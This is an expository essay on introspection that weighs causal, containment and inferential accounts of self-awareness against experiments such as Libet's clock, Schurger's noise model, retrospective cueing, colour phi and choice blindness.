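| Relation | What it rules out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness contains the state | Awareness without the state | The state may begin before the awareness |
| State contains the awareness | The state without awareness | A similar awareness may occur without the state |
| State and awareness are identical | Either one without the other | No difference in when they begin or end |

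In *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, Smithies uses "infallibility" to mean that people are never wrong when they believe they are in a state, and "self-intimation" to mean that they never miss a state they are in. Containment in one direction guarantees only one of these.

A case in which a state precedes the awareness of it would not by itself refute Kriegel's kind of view, because his theory is about conscious states. If Anna's anger began ten seconds before she was aware of it, Kriegel could say that the anger was unconscious for those ten seconds, and so could Rosenthal.

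### Two series in step

The second form of the parallelist account derives from psychophysical parallelism, the doctrine that every mental event has a matching event in the brain but neither causes the other. Leibniz, its most famous early defender, compared soul and body to two clocks that always agree because their maker built them perfectly. Wilhelm Wundt and other early experimental psychologists adopted versions that did not attribute the agreement to God.

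In Leibniz's version, God is the common source of both series. Without a common source, the match between them is hard to explain, since by Reichenbach's principle one series would have to cause the other. Feigl (1967), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, notes that many philosophers have accepted such correlations as "brute facts". He preferred to explain them by identity. On his theory, a pain and the corresponding brain process are a single event, which the person in pain knows directly and a physiologist knows indirectly.

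Parallelism between mind and brain is compatible with a delay between a state and the awareness of it. Suppose that one brain process accompanies Anna's anger and, ten seconds later, causes another that accompanies her realization that she is angry. Each mental event would then occur at the same time as its own brain process, but the realization would come ten seconds after the anger.

The doctrine also makes it hard to explain why anyone should trust a report. Anna's whisper is a physical event, so a strict parallelist must say that her brain caused it and her felt anger did not. Epiphenomenalism, which Feigl classes as a kind of parallelism, holds that brain processes cause feelings but feelings cause nothing. On that view, the brain process causes both the anger and the whisper.

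### Feigl's autocerebroscope

Feigl imagined an instrument, the autocerebroscope, that would show people their own brain processes on a screen as they occur. Suppose a woman listens to a tune while watching the screen. As she hears a note, a pattern of activity occurs in her temporal lobe. The instrument detects the activity and displays a picture of it. Light from the picture then reaches her eyes, and she sees a visual pattern.

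Each of these steps takes time. Feigl points out that there must be at least a "minute time lag" between the activity in the woman's temporal lobe and its appearance in her vision. The picture is therefore a later effect of the brain process. Apart from the lag, he says, one could call the match between the tune and the visual pattern a parallelism. But it is a parallelism between two experiences, one heard and one seen. The woman compares her experience of the note with another experience that the brain process helped to cause, not with the process itself.

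Philosophers disagree about how the experience of hearing the note relates to the activity in the temporal lobe. According to the identity theory, they are the same event, so the experience causes the picture on the screen. According to parallelism, the brain activity causes the picture and the experience merely accompanies that activity. According to epiphenomenalism, the activity causes both the picture and the experience. The picture would be the same in each case.

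Feigl accepted that his identity theory "does not differ in empirical consequences from a carefully formulated parallelism". One objection was that if the mind is identical with brain processes, it cannot survive the death of the brain, while on a parallelist view it might. Feigl replied that parallelism claims a universal law linking mental events to brain events, which would also rule out survival. J. J. C. Smart, another identity theorist, made a similar concession in 1959, writing that "no conceivable experiment" could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*).

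Paul Meehl, a colleague of Feigl's in Minnesota, used the instrument in a thought experiment about the identity theory in "The Compleat Autocerebroscopist" (1966). Suppose the woman says she hears a high note, but the screen shows the pattern that has always accompanied a low one. The instrument might be faulty, or she might be hearing a low note and reporting it wrongly. The supposed law linking patterns to notes might also be false, which would be a problem for both Feigl's identity theory and parallelism, because both require a one-to-one match.

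If her report is wrong, a causal theorist can place the error anywhere between the hearing and the words. Someone who believes that the awareness contains the hearing has to place it later, in her choice of a concept or a word. The picture of her hearing would not settle this, because it does not show her awareness of hearing. The instrument would also have to display the brain process that accompanies the awareness, so that an observer could see whether one process began before the other.

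### Explaining real mistakes

Containment explains why some judgments about one's own mind seem secure. But Smithies describes three kinds of case in which people are in a state without believing that they are. An infant can feel pain without having the concept of pain. An athlete injured during a football match may not notice the pain until the match ends. In an old initiation trick, someone threatens a student with a red-hot poker and then touches him with an ice cube. The student feels cold but believes that he feels pain.

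The infant and the athlete are counterexamples only to the claim that a pain always includes the belief that one is in pain. Kriegel could avoid them by saying that the awareness inside a conscious state is more basic than a belief. The student, who has the belief without the pain, is also a problem for the opposite view, that the belief includes the pain. He is a stock philosophical example, not an experimental result, and the threat may make him feel real pain for a moment. But to defend that view, the same explanation would have to work for every false belief about a present experience, which is unlikely.

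Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply by distinguishing awareness of one's hunger (thing-introspection) from awareness that one is hungry (fact-introspection). Thing-introspection requires no concepts. Someone who smells durian for the first time can attend to the experience without a concept for it. In fact-introspection, a person classifies the experience and can classify it wrongly. On this view, the student is aware of the cold he feels but misclassifies it as pain.

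Giustina and Kriegel think that the usual evidence against introspection counts only against fact-introspection. People are often unsure about the details of their own emotions and visual experiences, and philosophers disagree about whether conscious thought has a distinctive feel. Such failures to describe an experience correctly leave open whether the person was aware of it. Giustina and Kriegel suggest that thing-introspection may even be infallible.

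But people cannot put thing-introspection directly into words. Before someone can say that she is mildly hungry, she has to classify what she feels as hunger and as mild. Every spoken report therefore depends on classification, which can go wrong even if thing-introspection is infallible.

Chalmers's account has a similar limit. Mary's concept R gets its content from her own experience, but on one reading "red experience" means the kind of experience that red things normally cause in her community. Someone whose colour experiences have always been inverted could therefore form a correct direct phenomenal belief and still be wrong when she says "I am having a red experience".

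Smithies responds to the three cases by giving up the claim about belief. He argues that a person who is in pain always has justification for believing she is in pain, whether or not she believes it. The student has justification for believing he feels cold, but he doesn't use it and so falls short of ideal rationality. His view is compatible with any mistake a person might make, so it gives no indication of how often mistakes will happen, or when.

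### Whether a belief can contain an experience

It is harder to see how a belief could contain a pain than how one thought could contain another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for doubt. If beliefs consist of concepts, a pain seems to be the wrong kind of thing to be part of a belief. If having a belief means being disposed to act and reason in certain ways, it is also unclear how an experience could be part of the belief.

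David Papineau answers that a thought can include an experience much as a sentence can include a quoted word. The thought has the form "the experience: ___", and the experience itself fills the blank. The comparison illustrates containment but does not show that it is possible. Words are the right kind of thing to be part of a sentence, but whether experiences are the right kind of thing to be part of a thought is the point in dispute. Anna Giustina avoids the problem by holding that introspection first produces acquaintance with the experience, a state that contains the experience but is not a judgment. Shoemaker's proposal also avoids it, because on his view one brain process contains another.

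Even if one of these answers works, an awareness that contains an experience must end when the experience ends. Chalmers concedes this, and accepts that it limits the use of direct phenomenal beliefs in speech and in forming generalizations. Papineau thinks that people can think about a past experience again by recreating it in imagination. Chalmers also allows for "standing phenomenal concepts". *The Stalemate Between Causal and Constitutive Accounts of Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* (Pallagrosi and Cortesi, 2023) explains that such a concept keeps part of the content of a direct one after the experience is over. However, a recreated experience or a standing concept is a new state, and it can misrepresent the original.

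This matters for any report, because speaking takes time. Suppose a sharp pain lasts half a second and the person then says "That hurt". The awareness that contained the pain has ended before she speaks, so her words must depend on something the pain left behind. Even if the pain continues, earlier events in her brain have to produce the movements of her mouth. Someone who holds that the awareness of a state contains that state therefore still needs a causal explanation of the report.

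A causal theorist would say that Anna was angry for ten seconds before she registered it. Giustina and Kriegel could say that she was aware of the anger throughout and recognized it as anger after ten seconds. Her whisper comes at the same time on both descriptions, so the two views may differ little about the outward facts.

### The stalemate over acquaintance

Pallagrosi and Cortesi argue that a related dispute, between what they call causal and constitutive views of acquaintance, is close to a stalemate. Acquaintance here means direct awareness of an experience. On a causal view, acquaintance with a pain causes, enables or justifies knowledge about the pain, which takes the form of a judgment. On a constitutive view, acquaintance is itself a kind of knowledge, even if the person makes no judgment.

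Pallagrosi and Cortesi use Chalmers as their main example of a causal theorist and Giustina as their main example of a constitutive theorist. Chalmers and Giustina both believe that awareness can include the experience it is about, so their disagreement is different from the one between Armstrong and his critics. A reviewer of the article questioned the labels for much the same reason, and Pallagrosi and Cortesi agreed but could not find better ones.

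Giustina's argument starts from people with congenital analgesia, who have never felt pain. She imagines a world in which nobody can form concepts. In this world, Jimmy has felt pain and paid attention to it, while Saul has congenital analgesia. Jimmy seems to know something that Saul does not. Since neither can form concepts, this knowledge cannot be a judgment.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that Jimmy does have a concept, because direct phenomenal concepts do not require the ability to recognize a pain as belonging to a type. If attending to an experience automatically produces one, no one could attend to a pain without forming such a concept. Giustina's side can then imagine people who form concepts but never beliefs. Chalmers's defender can doubt that such people are possible, since it is hard to say what would stop someone with two concepts from combining them into a belief. Pallagrosi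 and Cortesi conclude that, without an independent argument, each side is assuming its own definition of knowledge.

They do suggest ways to defend the constitutive view. Few philosophers accept that attention alone forms a concept, and Chalmers told them he is now inclined to think a person can attend to a quality without forming one. If so, his view does not explain what Jimmy has gained before he forms the concept. They also cite Matt Duncan, who argues that people often reason from their awareness of what they perceive, and that they must know what they reason from.

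Measuring the time between a pain and the awareness of it would not resolve this dispute, because the two sides could agree on the timing and still disagree about what to call knowledge. Measurement is more relevant to the dispute between Armstrong and the containment theorists, because a pain that was conscious before the awareness of it began could not contain that awareness.

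## Whether a delay between state and awareness can be measured in people

No agreed instrument exists for timing awareness, so in the best-known experiment on the delay between a state and awareness of it, people were asked to time their own awareness with a clock.

### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied the decision to make a small movement. They tested six students, but the recordings from one were too poor to be very useful. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial once every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, the student flexed a wrist or some fingers whenever she felt like it. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

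Electrodes on the forearm timed the start of muscle activity. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins up to a second or more before a self-paced movement. The researchers could not measure it reliably in a single trial, so they averaged it over each series of 40 movements.

On average, the students placed their wish to move at 204 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active. In the 20 series where they reported no planning and the readiness potential had its most common shape, the potential began about 535 ms before the muscle activity, or some 340 ms before the reported wish. In series where the students had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 ms before the reported wish on average. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. They thought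 awareness might still play a role, because a person has 150 to 200 ms after the wish to veto the movement.

Haggard and Libet later argued that if the conscious intention comes after the start of the readiness potential, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not the cause of it. The order does rule out the intention as the cause of brain activity that began earlier. But it doesn't show that the readiness potential causes the intention, just as a barometer falling before a storm doesn't show that the barometer causes the storm.

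The students did not use the clock very accurately. As a check, the researchers gave them weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments and asked them to report when they felt each one. On average, the times they gave were 47 ms before the pulses occurred. One student was about 80 ms late on average, and another was more than 100 ms early in every session. The students also timed their awareness of actually moving at 86 ms before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggest that the students were aware of the brain's outgoing command, not the movement itself.

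These errors are too small to explain a gap of 340 ms. Correcting for the average error in timing the pulses makes the gap larger, since it moves the wish to about 150 ms before the movement. But the pulses were outside events whose true times the researchers knew. They had no independent time for the wish, so they could not check the students' reports of it in the same way. They also could not exclude an earlier phase of the wish that people forget at once, though they saw no experimental support for one.

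The result matters to the dispute over self-monitoring only if the decision begins when the readiness potential does. If so, the decision exists for about a third of a second before the person is aware of it. If the early part of the potential only leads up to the decision, the person could still become aware of the decision as it occurs.

### A readiness potential made of noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that the early part of the potential may be neither a decision nor preparation for a particular movement. In their model, a level of activity x receives a weak, steady push because the person knows she is supposed to move at some point. The activity also leaks away and fluctuates at random. In each short time step Δt, x changes by

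(I − kx)Δt + noise,

where I is the strength of the push and k is the rate of the leak. The movement begins when x crosses a threshold. Since the push is too weak to determine when this happens, the exact moment depends mostly on the noise.

Averaging then makes random brain activity look like preparation to move. Suppose someone picks out each time a share price rose to 100 and averages the weeks before. The average will climb towards 100 even if the price was moving at random, because every stretch in the sample ended with a rise. The readiness potential is this kind of average, since researchers line up the recordings by the moment of movement.

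Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model also closely reproduced the average shape of the readiness potential in 14 people, from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96).

They then added clicks at random times and told people to press a button as soon as they heard one. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when the noise has already brought them close to the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Because the clicks were unpredictable, the participants could not have been preparing for them.

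In this model, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. The participants placed their wish to move 152 ms before the movement, with a standard error of 33 ms. So the gap of a third of a second between decision and awareness may not exist. But the participants' times come from the same clock method, so the agreement can't show that the two events are simultaneous to within a few hundredths of a second.

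Libet and colleagues considered a random process with a threshold in their original article, but argued that something would still have to start the drift towards the threshold when the readiness potential begins. In Schurger's model, nothing needs to happen at that point, because the apparent start arises when researchers select stretches of noise that ended in a movement.

Noise may be only part of the explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a visual target and let them skip ahead whenever they liked. In other blocks, the experimenters told them when to skip. Before a skip, brain recordings became more similar across trials, and more so when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests that a fairly regular process precedes a free choice, but it does not show whether that process is the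 decision. Until someone can say when the decision occurs, Libet's 340 ms cannot count as a lag between a state and awareness of it.

### A tone after the movement

Another difficulty is that events after the movement affect when people say they decided. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, played a tone between 5 and 60 ms after each movement, to make the movement seem later than it was. The later the tone, the later people dated their decision. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after the muscles had begun to act. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. Delaying the video by 120 ms made them date the decision 44 ms later.

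Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer the time of a decision from the apparent time of the response, and that direct perception of an earlier brain event could have at most a small influence. This is good evidence for the inferential account of reports about timing. If participants had a reliable inner record of when they decided, a tone played after the response should not change the time they report.

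However, the video delay shifted the reports by only about a third of its length. The other evidence people used might have been an inner record of the decision or the feeling of the hand moving, which the video did not delay. The finding also concerns the time people give for a decision and leaves open how they know they made one. Similarly, a witness may see a car crash but work out when it happened from the news programme on the radio.

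### Cues that arrive late

Some experiments avoid the clock by trying to change when awareness occurs. Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013), in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, showed people a barely visible patch of stripes for 50 ms. The patch appeared in one of two circles, to the left or right of the point they were looking at. One of the circles also dimmed briefly, between 400 ms before the stripes and 400 ms after them, which drew attention to that side.

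When the dimming was on the same side as the stripes, people were better at detecting the stripes and judging their direction, and rated them as more visible. This was true even when the dimming came 400 ms after the stripes. The stripes seem to have left an unconscious trace that later attention could bring to awareness.

A late cue might instead have helped people to retain details of stripes that they had already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested this with 17 people, who turned a second patch until it matched the direction of the first. When people guess, their errors spread evenly over all directions, and when they have seen the stripes, their errors cluster around zero. If g is the share of guesses, the distribution of errors is therefore

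g × (flat distribution) + (1 − g) × (bell curve around zero).

A cue that helped people retain details would narrow the bell curve, while a cue that made them see more patches would reduce g. Almost all of the improvement came from a lower g, whether the cue was 100 ms or 400 ms late.

This supports late awareness, but someone who saw the stripes and then completely forgot them would also have to guess. The late cue might instead have preserved an experience that was already fading. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, also found that late cues help detection, especially of the faintest targets, and they take this to show that perception and memory are continuous. If they are right, there may be no sharp difference between seeing the stripes late and preserving an early experience of them.

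A more recent study used a spoken word as the late cue. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed a written word for 12 to 48 ms between strings of symbols, which made it very hard to see. About a fifth of a second after the word disappeared, people heard another word that was either related to it (such as "porcupine" for "hedgehog") or unrelated.

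After a related word, people were better at naming the written word and at telling whether there had been one. But they were no better at saying whether it was in capitals, or whether it had appeared above or below the centre of the screen. In the first experiment, with 15 people, those who named the word correctly also knew its case 93% of the time after an unrelated word, but 86% after a related one. In the second, with 18 people, those who named the word correctly also knew its position 98.5% of the time after an unrelated word, but 85.7% after a related one. The related word apparently brought the written word's meaning to awareness when its visual details were no longer available.

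The researchers corrected for lucky guesses. They also checked whether people had seen a few letters and worked out the rest from the related spoken word. If so, people who saw some letters should have known more about how the written word looked, and the spoken word should have changed the kinds of spelling errors they made. The researchers found neither effect. This makes it harder to argue that people had seen the written word clearly and then forgotten it, although they might still have been briefly aware of its meaning.

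*Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* describes an experiment in which people responded as soon as they detected a faint target. They responded faster when a sound came from the target's side after the target appeared, although the researchers had expected a late sound to delay awareness and therefore the response. Earlier studies of late cues also found faster responses. These results do not measure a delay in awareness, but they do not rule one out either, because a cue might bring some targets to awareness late and speed up the processing of others.

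These experiments all concern the time between something appearing on a screen and the awareness of it, so they are evidence that perception can remain unconscious for several tenths of a second. Armstrong and Kriegel could both accept the data. Armstrong would call the unconscious perception the state and say that the awareness of it came later. Kriegel could say that the conscious experience began only when the cue caused it, and that it included an awareness of itself from the start.

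### Two brain responses to a mistake

Mistakes are useful to study because experimenters know exactly when they occur. When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity appears over the front and middle of the scalp and peaks within about 100 ms. A slower positive voltage, the error positivity, follows roughly 200 to 500 ms after the mistake.

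In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues compared the two responses in a task where people had to look away from a sudden light. People often glance towards the light first and correct themselves without noticing the mistake. The early response was about the same size whether or not people noticed, but the later response was larger when they did. Other studies have found that the early response is also larger for noticed mistakes, so the contrast between the two is less clear than it appeared in this experiment.

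If the contrast holds, the brain marks a mistake before the person is aware of it, and sometimes the person never becomes aware of it. This fits Armstrong's claim that registration doesn't require words and resembles the sequence the causal account predicts. It also suggests that registration has more than one stage, so a single figure for the lag could be misleading.

A containment theorist could reply that a wrong glance is an act, not an experience, so nobody would expect it to contain awareness of itself. The theorist could also reply that the later response may reflect growing confidence that something went wrong, or the preparation of a report, in which case the start of that response is not the start of awareness.

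### Experience referred backwards in time

Libet had another reason for thinking that awareness takes time. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues had stimulated the surface of the brain in people undergoing surgery. Weak stimulation had to continue for up to half a second or more before the person felt anything. He inferred that an ordinary touch also requires about half a second of brain activity to reach awareness, although people don't seem to feel touches that late.

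Libet proposed that people become aware of a touch late but experience it as having occurred earlier. The first signal from the skin reaches the surface of the brain within a few hundredths of a second, and he suggested that the brain uses this signal to date the experience. In 1979 he and his colleagues tested this by stimulating the medial lemniscus, a pathway deep in the brain that carries touch signals upwards. Stimulation there also sends an early signal to the surface, but the stimulation had to last 200 ms to be felt. People still judged that the sensation began within a few hundredths of a second of its start.

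The physiologist John Eccles promoted backward referral as evidence that mental states are not brain states. Churchland (1981) rejected this in *On the Alleged Backwards Referral of Experiences*, arguing that Libet's data were insufficient to show that such referral occurs. Even if experiences do seem earlier than they are, she argued, the explanation most likely lies in the brain.

Her second point is the stronger one against Eccles. A letter written on Friday can carry Monday's date without anything travelling back to Monday. Similarly, a brain process can represent an event as having happened earlier. This is a reason to reject Eccles's conclusion, but it is compatible with Libet's claim about the delay.

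People's reports of when a touch seemed to occur cannot show whether Libet was right about the delay. If he was right, the time they report leaves the delay out, as with the late thoughts in Rosenthal's theory, so they would report the same time as if there were no delay.

### Colour phi

Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argue in "Time and the Observer" (1992) that over such short intervals there may be no fact about when an experience occurred. Dennett (1992), in *Temporal anomalies of consciousness*, makes the same case with an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes, and about 200 ms later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves and changes abruptly from red to green halfway across. Their brains cannot produce the change to green until the green spot has appeared, yet they seem to see the change before the green spot appears.

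Dennett describes two possible explanations. In the Orwellian one, named after the rewritten records in *1984*, the person is conscious of a stationary red spot and then of a stationary green one. A fraction of a second later, a false memory of movement replaces her memory of this. In the Stalinesque one, named after show trials, her brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives and adds the movement before she is conscious of either spot. She then correctly remembers an experience that was false from the beginning.

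Timing a button press would not settle the matter, because both the Orwellian and the Stalinesque accounts can explain the result. Suppose people are asked to press a button as soon as they are conscious of a red spot, and they are just as fast when a green spot follows as when none does. An Orwellian would say that they must have been conscious of the red spot before the green one appeared. A Stalinesque theorist would reply that the brain detected the red spot unconsciously and triggered the press, and that the conscious experience came later. The person's own report cannot decide between the two accounts, because she would have the same memory in either case.

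Dennett argues that the question need not have an answer, because the brain has no central place that a perception must reach to become conscious. In his Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain identify different features at different times and revise one another's results. The person may give different versions of events depending on when she is questioned, and none of them is the official record of what she experienced.

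The argument depends on this claim about the brain because the two readings could still differ even though no report can distinguish them. Similarly, a tree that burned down a century ago had a definite number of leaves, even if nobody can ever find out how many.

The best reply accepts that there is no central place but holds that there can still be facts about timing. When news of a fire spreads through an office, no one person's knowing counts as the office's knowing, and there is no exact second at which the office finds out. But if nobody has heard at nine o'clock and everybody has heard by half past, the office did not know at nine. Some theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when activity spreads widely through the brain in a similar way. The start would then be blurred, but if the blur lasted only 50 ms, there would still be a fact about whether the person was conscious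 of the red spot 200 ms before the green one.

On such a theory, brain recordings could favour one reading. The Orwellian reading would be more likely if the widespread activity occurred first for a stationary red spot and again after the green one, and the Stalinesque reading would be more likely if it occurred only once, after the green spot. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2024), in *Neural evidence for a two-stage model of conscious perception*, take the second possibility seriously, suggesting that an unconscious stage of processing comes before the conscious one when later events change how people perceive earlier ones.

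Dennett could object that calling this activity consciousness, rather than one of the things that make a report possible, is an arbitrary choice about when consciousness begins. That is a fair objection to any single experiment, but scientists often accept a marker because it explains many results at once, and a marker that did so here would be some evidence of when awareness begins. Dennett also thought it biologically implausible that the brain would waste 200 ms. The experiments with late cues make such a delay more plausible, at least for faint stimuli. His argument shows that reports alone cannot decide the order, but not that there is no order to discover.

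### Separating a late registration from a late report

Both the causal and the parallelist accounts are compatible with a delay in the report and with a delay between a stimulus and the experience of it. Only a delay between the state and its registration would count against the claim that the two occur together.

To isolate that delay, researchers would need one brain marker for the state and another for awareness of it, neither of which depended on what the person said. They would also need to justify their choice of markers, because brain activity that accompanies a conscious state may be a typical cause of it, a typical effect of it, or the state itself (*The Neuroscience of Consciousness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The time between two markers could therefore be the time between the state and one of its later effects, such as preparing to speak.

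Experiments without reports help with part of this. Cohen et al. (2024) looked for brain signals that separate sharply into two groups as the timing of the stimuli changes, as one would expect if people either see a stimulus or miss it. They repeated the experiment without reports to set aside the signals that belong to judging and reporting, though they acknowledge that people may still silently name or think about what they see. The signals they set aside matter as much here as those they kept, because a signal that appears only when people judge what they see is a candidate for the registration. Researchers could compare when it starts with when the remaining signals start.

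Deliberately delaying the registration would also help. In lectures in March 2026, Dehaene (2026) describes how a person who is busy with one target may become aware of a second target late, or not at all if it follows within about 400 ms. Researchers could start a mild pain while someone was busy in this way. If the marker for pain appeared on time and the marker for registration appeared late, by an amount that depended on the other task, the two would at least be separable. Researchers could also make magnetic recordings of the brain during late cues, as Sergent, Stockart and colleagues (2024) have begun to do. However, their experiment concerns awareness of a stimulus on a screen, as does the 2026 work with masked words. Neither was designed to compare when a pain or decision occurs with when the person becomes aware of it.

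An intervention like the imaginary drug that ended Anna's anger would give stronger evidence. If researchers ended the pain between the two markers and the registration still followed, the registration could not contain the pain, although it might contain a memory of it.

Even a clear lag might not persuade Kriegel, who could say that the pain was unconscious until the person became aware of it. To answer him, researchers would need evidence that the pain was conscious before then, but the usual evidence that a pain is conscious is that the person says she is aware of it.

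## Whether people's reports depend on the state, a common source or inference

A common source can produce a state first and the report of it later, so even a measured lag between them would not show what the report depends on. Psychologists have tested dependence more directly by changing something that affects people and checking whether their reports change accordingly.

### Reasons people give for their choices

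*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case for the inferential account. It argues that people explain why they did or felt something by judging how plausible it is that a given cause would have that effect, not by consulting a memory of the process. They base these judgments on theories they mostly share with the people around them. Their explanation is correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

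In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

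People also named causes that had no effect. The noise of a power saw in the hall made no detectable difference to students' ratings of a film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in these studies. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The word pairs may only have tipped the balance, in which case a student who mentioned his mother's detergent could have been naming a more important cause.

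### Observers who guess the same causes

Nisbett and Wilson's strongest evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that included a control group of observers. Women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The observers never saw the file. They read a one-line description of each fact and guessed how it would influence them. The researchers then calculated these correlations:

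| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to matter. The observers did just as well on intelligence (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups applied the same theories. They propose counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer with a general description of the case.

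Requiring a person's report to be more accurate than an observer's is useful because it excludes people who are right only because their case is typical. But someone with real access to her own thinking would also do no better than an observer if her case were typical. A person can also do better than an observer without such access. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who knows from experience that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back.

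The figures are also imprecise. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Averages can also conceal accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant less and the other half like her more, its average effect could be zero even if every reader correctly described how it affected them. Critics who reanalysed the experiment concluded that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

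### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test explanations without estimating average effects. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. People noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when suspicions they mentioned only later were included. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

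Some people praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those details cannot have been why they chose the other face. The explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs were also much alike, which suggests that people often construct both in the same way. But they might still consult a real memory when the photograph matches it and improvise only when it doesn't. Many of the preferences were also probably slight, so people may have had little to remember.

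### Sensations and attitudes

Anna could be right that she is angry but wrong about why, perhaps blaming the interruptions when the cause is a hot room. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is about the causes of responses. They grant that a person knows her current sensations and what she is paying attention to. About her emotions, evaluations and plans, they say only that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit her with better "knowledge" than an observer's, and the quotation marks are theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them as allowing near certainty about attitudes too, which goes further than their article does.

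In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, students who wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had a free choice, moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. They could report an attitude but not that it had changed, which is a reason for caution about such reports.

Peter Carruthers extends the inferential account to attitudes themselves in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people understand their own minds with the same faculty that evolved for understanding others. When people apply it to themselves, it receives their sensations, mental images and inner speech as well as their behaviour, but it never receives a judgment or a decision directly. If the words "I'll leave now" run through Anna's mind, the faculty interprets them as a decision, much as it would if she heard a colleague say them.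 The interpretation is so quick that it seems to her that she simply knows what she has decided.

Carruthers draws on studies of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In one case, researchers showed the instruction to walk only to the patient's right hemisphere. He got up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the instruction, yet he seemed unaware that he was guessing. A defender of direct access can reply that people guess only when access fails, as it would in these patients.

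According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Gopnik found that children who have just been tricked can't report their own earlier false belief until they are old enough to attribute false beliefs to others. She compares adults to chess experts, who seem to just see that a move is strong because they no longer notice the theory behind their judgment. But a child without the concept of a false belief couldn't report one even with perfect access to it.

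Carruthers applies his inferential theory only to attitudes. Anna's inner speech still causes her report, so he could accept a causal account of how she knows what words ran through her mind. To test his view of attitudes by intervention, researchers would have to change a person's decision without changing her inner speech, images, feelings or behaviour. He predicts that her report would stay the same.

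### Three designs for a confidence rating

People's confidence ratings are easier to study than the reasons they give. In a typical experiment, a person sees a faint shape, chooses between two answers and rates her confidence. The researchers know whether she was right, so they can measure how well her ratings separate her correct answers from her mistakes. The target state is the evidence in her brain that she based her choice on.

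Maniscalco and Lau (2016) compared three kinds of model for such ratings. To simplify the models, let d be +1 if a diamond appears on the left and −1 if on the right. Let x be the signal that determines the choice, y the signal that determines the rating, and e and f independent random noise.

- Single channel: x = d + e, and y = x
- Dual channel: x = d + e, and y = d + f
- Hierarchical: x = d + e, and y = x + f

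In each design, the person answers "left" if x is positive and "right" if it is negative, and is more confident the more strongly y supports that answer. The single-channel design has no separate registration, so it comes closest to containment. In the dual-channel design, the stimulus is a common source of the choice and the rating. The hierarchical design matches the causal account, because a later stage reads the signal that determines the choice and adds its own errors.

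The designs differ most after mistakes. If e and f both have a standard deviation of 1, the person answers correctly 84% of the time in every design. When she is wrong, y contradicts her answer 84% of the time in the dual-channel design and about 32% of the time in the hierarchical one, but never in the single-channel design. So a person with two independent channels would often realize she had made a mistake, but with only one channel she could only feel unsure.

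Maniscalco and Lau tested the models on an illusion in which a second shape, shown just after the first, makes the first hard to see. Changing the interval between the shapes can change how visible people say the first one was, even if they identify it equally well. It also changed how well their visibility ratings predicted whether they had identified the shape correctly. Hierarchical models fitted the results best after a penalty for complexity. However, the ratings were of visibility and came from only one kind of illusion.

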